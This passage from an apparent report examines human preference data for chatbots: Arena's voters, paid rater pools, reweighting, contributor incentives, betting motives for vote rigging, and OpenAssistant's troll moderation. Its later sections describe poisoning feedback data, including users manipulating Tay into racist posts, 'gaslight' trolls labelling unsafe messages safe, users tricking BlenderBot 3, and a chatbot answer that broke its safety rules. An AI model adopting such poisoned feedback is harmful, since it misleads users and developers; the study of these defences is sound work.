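Arena also has heavy contributors. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 voter identifiers in the log. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on pairs of unchanged models, roughly 60 or 70 each, while the rest cast two or three on average. The identifiers come from network addresses, so a whole university can count as one voter, and one person who votes at home and at work can count as two. Votes may therefore be more or less concentrated among individuals than these figures suggest.

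Experienced voters are slightly harsher. When judging the same pair of models in the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. This doesn't show whether they favour different models, which would matter more for the ranking.

### Paid pools

Paid raters are not representative of humanity either. DeepMind trained Sparrow, an experimental chatbot from 2022, on judgements from raters it recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, report that all of the raters lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. The raters were 54% women and 45% men, and 81% were white, close to the white share of the British population. But 61% were between 25 and 44, only 12% were 55 or older, and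 all had a university degree.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper includes a voluntary survey answered by 19 of its labellers. About three-quarters were under 35, the numbers of men and women were similar, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. With so few answers, the percentages could easily be off by 20 points.

The skew among Sparrow's raters came largely from DeepMind's decision to ask for British graduates who spoke English natively. DeepMind could have changed those criteria to recruit other people. A volunteer site can advertise in new places or add languages, but it can't decide who contributes.

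Several recent projects have recruited a more balanced group of contributors. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, which sells access to research participants. Prolific paid 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom to compare chatbots, and set recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The participants gave 119,890 judgments on five questions, or about one conversation per person, so a small group of enthusiasts could not dominate the results.

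Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 participants, was designed to record who its raters were. According to the same paper, only 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in languages other than English, and its balanced samples cover only the United States and United Kingdom, with 473 people in total. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries.

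| Pool | Basis for the figures | Gender | Age | Place and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, volunteers | 270 survey answers | 89.1% male | Median 26 | Mostly English and Spanish messages |
| Arena, volunteers | Public vote log, 2023–24 | Not in the log | Not in the log | About 57% English prompts |
| InstructGPT, paid | 19 survey answers | Roughly even | About 75% under 35 | Mostly US and Southeast Asia |
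| Sparrow, paid | Statistics on raters | 54% female | 61% aged 25–44 | All in the UK |
| HUMAINE, paid | 23,404 participants | No target | Targets for 18–34, 35–54 and 55+ | US and UK |
| Community Alignment, paid | 3,603 annotators | Balanced for 2,215 people | Balanced for 2,215 people | Five countries, 66% not in English |

Paying contributors gives a project more control over its sample, but the largest of these efforts still reached only five countries. Hiring people doesn't remove the problem of heavy contributors either. On average, Anthropic's crowdworkers each supplied many times more conversations than voters in Arena's busiest 1%.

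### Whether different groups choose differently

A skewed sample does little harm if the missing people would have voted the same way as those who took part. HUMAINE was designed to test whether they would. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. Participants then said which model was better overall and on four narrower criteria, with ties allowed.

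Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models for each group and measured how far each model's rank in the group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium had the clearest age pattern. It came first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher as participants' age increased, and it came first in the older groups in both countries.

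Gemini 2.5 Pro was also first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model after Petrova and colleagues adjusted the results to match census data. So a leaderboard based only on votes from Americans under 35 would have had a different model in first place. OpenAssistant's survey suggests that most of its contributors were under 35, and if Arena's voters are mostly hobbyists and researchers, most of them may be under 35 too.

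Some of the movement must be chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or around 130 to 190 per model, and many models in the lower half of the table had such similar scores that a small error could move one several places. But the political and ethnic groups were about as large as the age groups, so chance should have affected all three figures about equally. The extra movement between age groups is therefore probably real, while the shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places are harder to distinguish from noise.

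Prolific also has a commercial interest in finding that demographics matter, since it sells samples with chosen demographics. It has published the data, so others can check the result.

HUMAINE's participants also talked about different things from Arena's programmers. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport at 8.8%. Only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help. Comparing the two leaderboards would therefore mix the effect of who votes with the effect of what they ask.

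*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found much less variation on a related question. Its 550 participants, mostly in the United States and United Kingdom, chose the better of two actions in everyday situations. Ten people responded to each situation. The share of choices that displayed a given trait was about the same across nationalities, ages and genders.

This is some evidence against large demographic differences, but it concerns how a person should act, not which chatbot answer is better. The comparison also averages over many situations, so two groups could disagree about most of them and still choose, say, the more assertive action equally often.

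Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in five countries to look for differences in values. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, with four possible answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced. For instance, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort and another secular advice.

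The analysis used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had a substantial number towards each end of both scales. People within countries differed so much that adding a few voters from a missing country would not capture what its people want.

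These results probably overstate how much people disagree about ordinary pairs of answers, because the researchers chose the answers to bring out differences in values. The main results also describe the overall spread of opinion and don't break it down by age, gender or ethnicity. So they are evidence that preferences vary a great deal, but not that people's demographic group predicts their preferences well.

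### Preferences that no vote can record

Recruiting representative voters is not enough if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 language models and scored the replies on the same two scales. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people's scores fell within the models' range.

An ordinary preference dataset would miss most of the rest. The researchers took four answers at a time from a single model, as a developer might before asking people to choose. Averaged across models, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. A voter who wanted an answer that was missing could only pick the least unsuitable one, and the dataset would record that choice as an ordinary preference.

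To test how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o as a simulated rater that always favoured one chosen value. They trained Llama models on its choices by several methods, including DPO, and measured how often the trained models expressed that value more strongly than the original model. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models did so only slightly more often than chance. The rate rose to between 70% and 90% when one model had written four deliberately varied answers to each prompt.

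The simulated rater was far more consistent than any person, so careless voting cannot explain the poor result with the original answers. It made some errors in recognising the values, but the same rater judged both conditions. Asking for varied answers took only a short instruction to a single model.

Arenas are similar, but they show two answers instead of four, both from models that their developers have already trained to please a broad public. Recruiting more religious voters, for example, would change the results only when one of the answers offered something those voters preferred.

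### Reweighting the votes

Where groups do choose differently and the site knows who belongs to which, it can correct for an unbalanced crowd by counting some votes more than others. Pollsters do this routinely. Each person's weight is

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the voters

Suppose 1,000 people compare models X and Y. Group A makes up 90% of the voters but 50% of the population, and group B makes up the rest of both.

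| | Voters | Share of population | Votes for X | Weight per vote | Weighted votes for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 50% | 495 (55%) | 0.56 | 275 |
| Group B | 100 | 50% | 35 (35%) | 5 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 530 (53%) | – | 450 (45%) |

Before weighting, X wins 53% of the comparisons and leads by 21 points on Arena's scale. After weighting the same votes, it wins 45% and trails by 35 points. Both results are correct, the first for the people who visited the site and the second for the public.

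The correction makes the estimate less precise. The unweighted 53% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while the weighted 45% has one of about 5, because half of the result now comes from 100 people. The 1,000 weighted votes give an estimate about as precise as 360 votes from a balanced crowd would.

The problem becomes severe when a group is nearly absent. If only 10 of the 1,000 voters belonged to group B, each of their votes would count 50 times. One of them changing their vote would move the result by 5 percentage points, and the margin of error would grow to about 15 points. A dishonest voter who claimed to belong to group B would have the same power. If no members of group B voted, the site would have no votes to weight and could only assume that the group would have voted like other voters.

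Dividing real datasets into groups quickly leaves too few votes to determine some groups' preferences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later version of the HUMAINE data, with 174,000 votes. After narrowing the data to 15 models to get enough votes on each pair, it reports 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the smallest group supplied about 13 votes per pair on average. If those votes split seven to six, the group could still strongly prefer either model.

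Petrova and colleagues reduce this difficulty by estimating all the groups together. Their method gives every model an overall score and then a separate adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. It pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the data clearly support them, which keeps a few odd votes from a small group from having much effect. The final score for a population is

population score = overall score + (1/√3) × (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment)

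where each adjustment is an average over the groups, weighted by their shares in the census. The factor 1/√3 keeps three adjustments together on about the same scale as one.

This makes better use of sparse data, but it relies on the effects being additive. If older Hispanic voters like a model for reasons that apply neither to older people nor to Hispanic people in general, the formula won't capture that preference. The method also pulls small groups' adjustments towards zero, which removes some of their real differences.

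No such method can work unless the site's operators know which group each voter belongs to. Without that information, the operators in the example above would know only that X won 53% of the votes. If group B voted exactly like group A, 53% is also right for the public. If group B chose X 80% of the time while group A was evenly divided, the correct figure is 65%. If nothing is known about group B's choices, the public's win rate for X could be anywhere from 29% to 74%. More votes from the same crowd would make the 53% more exact but would not narrow that range.

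Arena's public log allows some reweighting because it records the language of each prompt. An analyst could count votes on Hindi prompts more heavily to match the number of Hindi speakers. Reweighting by age or gender would require the site to ask its visitors, and some would leave, refuse or lie. Paid datasets can include this information from the start. Because Community Alignment records each annotator's country, *PLURAL* could extract 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil to train a separate model for each country.

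Even with complete records, it is hard to test the assumption that the members of a group who took part resemble those who didn't. A 60-year-old who compares new chatbots for fun may have more in common with a 26-year-old programmer than with most other 60-year-olds. Counting that person's vote five times brings the crowd's average age closer to the public's, but may not bring its preferences much closer. The same doubt applies to Prolific's participants, who have signed up to do online studies for money, though the company can recruit more people from underrepresented groups.

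## What contributors are rewarded for

What contributors do depends on their rewards as well as their instructions. OpenAssistant gave volunteers points, Arena gives visitors free use of chatbots, and paid projects offer money. People can earn any of these without working carefully, though some projects make that harder than others.

### Points in OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant's volunteers earned points for each task they completed. Kilcher and colleagues describe daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and levels that rose as volunteers earned points. They thought volunteers at higher levels might one day get first pick of the more interesting tasks.

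Contributors earned more points for harder tasks, such as replying as the assistant, than for easier ones, such as writing a prompt. The tasks themselves were also an attraction. In the project's survey, 62% of respondents found them enjoyable and engaging, although 41% found them repetitive.

OpenAssistant held back a large share of the points until other users had judged the work, because if points came only from finishing tasks, the fastest way up the leaderboard would be to write many poor replies. A reply gained many more points if other users ranked it highly and did not consider it spam, and its writer could lose points if users labelled it spam or voted it down.

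An example with invented numbers shows why the deductions matter. Suppose a reply can earn 10 points. A careful reply takes 15 minutes, and other users like it 80% of the time. A careless one takes 3 minutes, and other users like it 10% of the time and label it spam half the time. A reply pasted from a chatbot takes 1 minute and is received as well as the careful one.

| Points per hour | Careful reply | Careless reply | Pasted reply |
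|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 points at once | 40 | 200 | 600 |
| 2 at once, 8 more if others like it | 34 | 56 | 504 |
| The same, minus 5 for a spam label | 34 | 6 | 504 |

Withholding points narrows the gap, but the careless writer still earns more by posting five times as many replies. Only the deduction removes the incentive to be careless. Neither measure discourages pasting, because reviewers judge a reply's quality and can't see how long it took to write.

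Deferral also depends on honest reviewers. The software assigned most reviews as tasks, so a volunteer couldn't easily get a particular reply sent to friends. But users could also label any message they came across. The project's settings called for three reviews of each reply, so two friends could have formed a majority. Even honest reviewers reward what they like, which may include a confidently stated mistake that none of them checked.

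The rankings had less protection than the replies. Kilcher and colleagues use replies as their example of work that earns points later, and they describe no similar bonus for ranking well. The guidelines told volunteers to read every reply and put factual accuracy first, but someone could still complete the task by dragging the replies into a random order. A bonus for agreeing with the other two rankers would have discouraged this, but it would also have penalised honest minority opinions.

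In its guidelines, the project asked for concise replies and told rankers to ignore length. Yet the website's page for writing replies had a progress bar that the designers had added to encourage longer messages. The bar may have helped prevent one-line answers, but it also encouraged people who had already said enough to keep writing.

### Pasted chatbot text

OpenAssistant collected its data soon after ChatGPT became popular, and its guidelines told volunteers not to copy text from ChatGPT. The project banned people it caught copying and deleted their contributions. It also searched for stock phrases in which ChatGPT describes itself or the limits of its knowledge, and it encouraged users to vote down generic replies.

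The phrase search could catch only careless copying, since most chatbot answers to a question about cooking or history don't mention chatbots. Votes were even less reliable, because a fluent pasted answer could easily beat a volunteer's own attempt. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could not remove all the ChatGPT text and that some users may have automated their entries, but they don't estimate how much remains. This remainder is separate from the messages that the dataset counts as synthetic, which the project knew about.

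Replies pasted from ChatGPT affect the preference data as well as the text. If volunteers ranked a pasted reply above a handwritten one, a reward model trained on the ranking would learn to favour ChatGPT's style. Checking the rankings for careless voting would not reveal the problem, because the volunteers could be ranking sincerely.

### Whether points improve the work

Some controlled evidence on points comes from image tagging, which is closer to labelling than to choosing between answers. In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation and performance*, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) had people describe images with tags. Participants who saw points, levels or a leaderboard produced more tags than a control group that saw none of these, but their tags were no better.

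The experiment supports the worry about volume, but it doesn't test OpenAssistant's main idea of deferring points until contributions are judged. Its participants earned points for the number of tags they produced, without waiting for anyone to judge them. OpenAssistant didn't compare its contributors with a group that received no points, so the effect of deferral on its data is unknown.

### Free chatbots in arenas

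Arena's visitors get free answers from models that might otherwise require a subscription. Zhao and colleagues call this the main attraction of such sites and note that visitors are not rewarded for voting carefully. The labelling company Scale AI uses the same incentive for its rival arena, SEAL Showdown. Contributors are unpaid but get access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

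Visitors get their reward, the two answers, before they vote, so they can leave without voting, and many do. The investment-research firm Sacra reports 700 million conversations and 82 million votes on Arena by June 2026, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations involved only one model, so the visitor had nothing to compare.

Voters have a few small incentives. Voting reveals the models' names, but a random vote reveals them too. Visitors who want to continue the conversation have more reason to choose carefully, because the next two models receive the winning answer as context. But about 70% of votes in the mid-2025 data were the first of a session, so more than half of the sessions must have ended after a single vote.

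A single vote changes the ranking too little to give voters much reason to check answers carefully. For a model with 43,000 votes, turning one loss into a win raises its score by less than 0.02 points. Checking two answers properly took the graduate students in Chiang and colleagues' study three to five minutes. LMArena reported more than two million votes a month when it launched its paid service in 2025. At the students' pace, checking the answers for that many votes would take at least 100,000 hours.

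Free access has two advantages over points. Many visitors arrive with a question they want answered, so their prompts are realistic and they have a reason to read at least one of the answers. They also gain nothing by voting hundreds of times, so an apathetic visitor to Arena is likely to cast only two or three bad votes, while someone chasing a place on a leaderboard might produce hundreds of bad rankings.

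Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might make careless voters think harder or abstain. But the extra work would drive some people away, and arenas don't pay voters to make up for it. Zhao and colleagues consider balancing quality and participation the main difficulty for such sites.

### Who profits from the ranking

Voters gain almost nothing from an accurate ranking, but other people have a growing financial interest in the result. Developers publicize high rankings. Zhao and colleagues mention that Google's chief scientist cited Arena when announcing a successful model. Arena's ranking is also a standard for other tests. AlpacaEval, WildBench, MixEval and Arena-Hard, which use models as judges, all supported their methods by showing that their results matched Arena's.

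Arena became a business gradually. In an early statement as a company, LMArena said it hadn't fully worked out how to make money but knew AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. It then began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. Customers get detailed analyses based on visitors' feedback, along with samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery dates.

LMArena, now called Arena, announced a $150 million investment in January 2026 in *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, was then about $30 million. By June it had reached $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200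 Million Series B* (2026). Arena said in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, as quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. When it launched its paid evaluation service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and to keep a sizable share of its comparisons for public and open-source models. Obvious favouritism would also be bad for business, since customers pay for evaluations that others trust. Still, developers can benefit from their relationship with the site in less obvious ways, such as by privately testing many model versions, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes.

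Arena also has mixed commercial incentives to police its votes. Sacra notes that the company's growth depends on how actively developers test and release models, and those tests need a steady supply of voters. Strict checks would make the results more trustworthy but could leave Arena fewer votes to sell.

People with no connection to AI can profit from the ranking through prediction markets, where they trade contracts on future events. A contract bought for 40 cents pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has offered contracts on AI models since 2023. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) reports that Kalshi would use Arena's leaderboard to settle its contract on the best model of 2025, and that trading had reached $8.1 million by late August. Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based rival, also names the leaderboard as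 its source in the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

DeFi Rate, a site that promotes prediction markets, lists the trading volume of Polymarket's and Kalshi's monthly contracts in *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). From August 2025 to October 2026, volume totaled about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. These totals count a contract again each time it changes hands, so they are much larger than the amount anyone could win by changing the result.

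Even a modest bet can make vote rigging worthwhile. Someone who buys 10,000 contracts at 5 cents each spends $500, and each contract pays $1 if a given model finishes first. If the model has a 5% chance of finishing first, the expected payout is also $500. If rigging raises that chance to 15%, the expected payout rises to $1,500.

The settlement rules make short-lived or tiny changes in the leaderboard valuable. For the contracts ending in December 2026, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time on the last day of the month, and Polymarket checks it at noon. If two models share a rank, both markets compare their scores, and Polymarket uses unrounded values, so a fraction of a point can decide the result. Both use the ranking without style control, which does not adjust for the length or formatting of answers.

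Even if Arena corrected its ranking the next day, it would probably be too late to change the payouts. Neither PYMNTS nor DeFi Rate reports that anyone has rigged votes to win a bet. But because of the betting markets, someone can now have a motive to rig votes without caring which chatbot people use.

### Money and checks in paid labelling

Payment by the task rewards speed. At $1 per comparison, a worker who spends five minutes on each earns $12 an hour, and one who spends a minute earns $60. Raising the rate doesn't necessarily improve quality. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid workers different rates for sorting images and solving word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but gives people a reason to work slowly.

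Paying contributors is useful because an employer can attach conditions to the money. Applicants may have to pass a screening test, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT. The employer can also mix in check questions that look like ordinary comparisons but have a known right answer. Workers who fail too many may lose pay or be dismissed. Because they don't know which questions are checks, they have to treat every comparison as a possible check.

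Suppose each worker faces 20 hidden checks and must get at least 16 right. Someone clicking at random passes 0.6% of the time, while a careful worker who gets 90% of the checks right passes 96% of the time. A worker who is careful on half the comparisons and guesses on the rest gets about 70% right and passes 24% of the time. On an arena, just three checks would use up all of the average person's votes on questions the site could already answer, and a random voter would still pass all three one time in eight.

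Check questions work only when one answer is clearly better. They can catch people who don't read, but they don't show whether someone takes care over close comparisons, and a worker who suspects that a question is a check can try harder on it. While building HelpSteer2, Nvidia instead removed annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues. This method also covers close comparisons, but it risks dismissing people for unusual tastes.

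Bonuses can improve quality in some tasks. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that paying extra for accurate results helped with proofreading, where people who put in more effort find more errors. Bonuses should help less in tasks where effort makes little difference, such as choosing between two equally good poems.

Chatbots have made it easier for paid workers, too, to skip the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from language models. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at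 about 30% when workers received no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by about half.

Those estimates are from 2023 and concern writing, where a chatbot saves workers far more time than it does when they choose between two answers. They are most relevant to projects that ask workers to write prompts, replies or reasons for their choices. In June 2025, the magazine *Inc.* reported that contributors to Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024 had submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT, according to internal documents. Scale said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached its customers.

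A worker could also let a chatbot make the choice. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. A worker who relied on such a model would probably pass most hidden checks and might look more consistent than colleagues who did the reading themselves.

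## Trolling and spam in open collections

Trolls post abuse, approve bad answers and mark down good ones. OpenAssistant relied mainly on other volunteers to catch these contributions.

### Checks on each message

When a troll submitted an insulting prompt, the site showed it to other volunteers before anyone could reply. They marked whether it was spam and whether it contained hate speech, sexual content or personal information. They could also rate it on five-point scales, such as rude to polite. Replies went through a similar review. LAION's instruction page for reviewers, *Classifying an assistant reply*, told them to skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. This reduced guessing, but it meant that false claims on difficult subjects were judged only by reviewers who felt confident about them.

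Kilcher and colleagues list settings that required three reviews of each prompt and an acceptance score of at least 0.6. If the score is the share of reviewers who approve, two approvals out of three were enough. When a prompt failed, its whole conversation tree ended. This saved a lot of work, because the project aimed for nine messages per tree and every message needed reviews. A bad reply that passed review did more damage, because deleting it later meant deleting every message below it, including good ones.

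The software removed a message if several users marked it as spam, or if it received more than four red flags. It halted a tree when more than 25 people declined to reply to one of its messages. Messages labelled as hateful, sexual or otherwise against the guidelines went to volunteer moderators, and users could also report messages to them directly. Moderators could delete one message or everything a user had written. The project kept deleted messages in its database but did not export them for training.

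Moderators also had a page called the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their contributions. It let a few moderators concentrate on the users most likely to be causing trouble. It could also help them find users whose messages were each only slightly bad, and who might otherwise have lost a few points for spam without attracting a moderator's attention.

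If a ranking like this adds up complaints without dividing by the number of contributions, prolific users will rise on it even when their work is good. Trolls can also push an honest user up the list by downvoting them. Moderators used the Trollboard only to decide where to look, so they could correct such mistakes before deleting anything. Kilcher and colleagues call it effective but don't report how many trolls it exposed or how many honest users appeared on it.

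### Merging conflicting rankings

Rankings needed a different defence because a hostile ranking contains no offensive words for a reviewer to notice. OpenAssistant collected three rankings of each set of replies and merged them with a variant of Tideman's method. The software counts how many people prefer each reply in every pair. It then accepts the results one at a time, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

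Suppose replies A and B are both good and C is nonsense. Two honest volunteers rank C last but disagree about which of A and B is better, while a troll ranks C first.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest volunteer 1 | A | B | C |
| Honest volunteer 2 | B | A | C |
| Troll | C | A | B |
| Merged ranking | A | B | C |

A and B each beat C by two votes to one, so the nonsense reply still ranks last despite the troll's vote. A also beats B by two to one, with the troll casting the deciding vote. A hostile ranking can therefore determine the result when honest people disagree, though here the damage is small because both replies are good.

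Skipping contradictory results matters when majorities form a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With only three rankings, every result in such a loop is two to one, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties.

Many of the project's merges were probably just majority votes. The published settings, which changed during the collection, allowed at most two replies to each message, and with two replies Tideman's method is the same as a majority vote.

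### How much abuse the moderation caught

To test the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues used Detoxify, a program that scores text for several kinds of toxicity. They ran it on 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Of these, 3,422 had failed review or been removed by moderators, and 71,359 had stayed in the dataset. The researchers left out unfinished trees, whose messages moderators might still have removed.

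| Average Detoxify score | Deleted messages | Kept messages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.63% | 0.99% |
| Obscenity | 1.97% | 0.57% |
| Threats | 0.41% | 0.10% |
| Insults | 2.09% | 0.72% |
| Attacks on an identity | 0.65% | 0.12% |
| Sexually explicit content | 1.39% | 0.18% |

The deleted messages scored roughly three to eight times as high, depending on the measure. This is good evidence that crude abuse was much more likely to be deleted than ordinary text. Kilcher and colleagues go further and say it shows that the moderation was effective.

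If Detoxify's toxicity scores are treated as probabilities, about 158 of the deleted messages and about 705 of the 71,359 kept messages would be toxic. The second figure is inflated by the small scores that Detoxify gives to harmless messages, which add up over so many messages. Even so, more abuse could have stayed in the dataset than was removed.

The share of bad messages that the project caught is also unknown, because nobody knew how many there were. An independent review of a random sample of kept messages would have given an estimate. In the project's survey, 59% of respondents agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality and 11% disagreed, but the respondents were mostly keen contributors giving a general impression.

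Most deleted messages were not toxic. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that many contained factual errors or bad grammar, and some were acceptable messages below a deleted one. OpenAssistant's description of the dataset adds that a wrong language tag was a frequent reason for deletion. So the 4.6% deletion rate can't be used as an estimate of how common trolling was.

A toxicity detector also misses the kinds of sabotage that would matter most for preference data. It gives a score close to zero to a polite answer with a false date in it, and to a good reply that a group of accounts has ranked last.

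All this checking took a lot of work. When OpenAssistant closed in October 2023, its founders said they could no longer justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and moderation teams, according to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*.

### Trolls in feedback to public chatbots

A chatbot that learns from its users' reactions is harder to protect from trolls, because usually only one person sees each answer and nobody reviews that person's reaction. Microsoft's Tay, which learned partly from its conversations on Twitter, went online in March 2016 without checks like OpenAssistant's. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

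Meta was more cautious with a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the company would train later versions in large batches instead of updating the model during conversations. This left time to filter the feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, before training on it.

To find out which filters work, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test called SafetyMix. The task was to train a small language model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled and divided them among imaginary users, about ten each. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls of one of several types. The standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of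 all labels were wrong.

Each training set had only 200 messages. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving equal weight to errors on safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

Each filter first trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels of the rest. One filter removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all of a user's labels if too many of them disagreed. A third removed all labels from the worst users, then the suspicious labels from everyone else. A fourth scored each label by combining its own trustworthiness with the average trustworthiness of the same user's other labels.

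| Error rate after training | No trolls | Standard trolls | Trolls who call everything safe | Trolls who label at random | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
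| Remove exactly the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best holds only for methods that also look at individual labels. Against standard trolls, judging users alone gave an error rate of 23%, compared with 19% for judging labels alone. Removing a whole user throws away the fifth of a standard troll's labels that are correct, and sometimes all the work of a helper whom the filter misjudged. Judging both users and labels cut the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect filtering would achieve.

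The best filter removed 83% of the standard trolls' bad labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were good. Losing those good labels is acceptable when 40% of all labels are wrong, but in a cleaner dataset the same filter might do more harm than good. In the test without trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

None of the filters in the table helped against "gaslight" trolls, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and always mark them as safe. Filtering made the results worse. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the models had little basis for detecting the false labels. Users can also give positive feedback to unsafe messages without intending to deceive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for an answer that broke its safety rules. The praise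 may have been sincere, since the user got what they had asked for.

User scores also need enough labels from each person. Suppose a model's predictions differ from 20% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a troll's, and a site removes anyone whose labels differ from the predictions more than half the time. With ten labels each, the site removes 85% of trolls and fewer than 1% of honest users. With three labels each, about as many as the average Arena visitor gives, it removes 78% of trolls and 10% of honest users. If 5% of users are trolls, most of the people removed after three labels are honest.

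A paid project described in *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had more labels to compare, because eight crowdworkers labelled each Reddit post by its stance on Brexit. The researchers found that some prolific workers had labelled posts without reading them, even though these workers had high approval ratings on the hiring platform. They removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time, then had the affected posts relabelled. That limit was lenient, because someone picking one of the three labels at random would match the majority about a third of the time.

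### User scores on real feedback

SafetyMix combined real messages with simulated trolls. Ju and colleagues also tested user scores on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged which of these were bad responses, and an existing safety classifier was better at finding them when it also used the sender's other messages. Unlike SafetyMix, which tested the detection of false labels, this experiment tested the detection of bad messages.

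Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, estimate that about 30% of participants tried to trick BlenderBot 3 or sent it toxic messages. For this estimate, they counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary.

They trained reward models to predict whether people would judge a message good or bad, and tested them on messages that three crowdworkers had judged the same way.

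| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | 80.7% |
| The same clicks after removing suspicious users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered clicks | 89.2% |

Removing suspicious users closed only about a sixth of the gap between the clicks and the crowdworkers' labels, although the users had supplied four times as many judgments. The comparison favours the crowdworkers' labels, because crowdworkers also judged the test messages. Even so, the improvement is much smaller than one would expect from SafetyMix.

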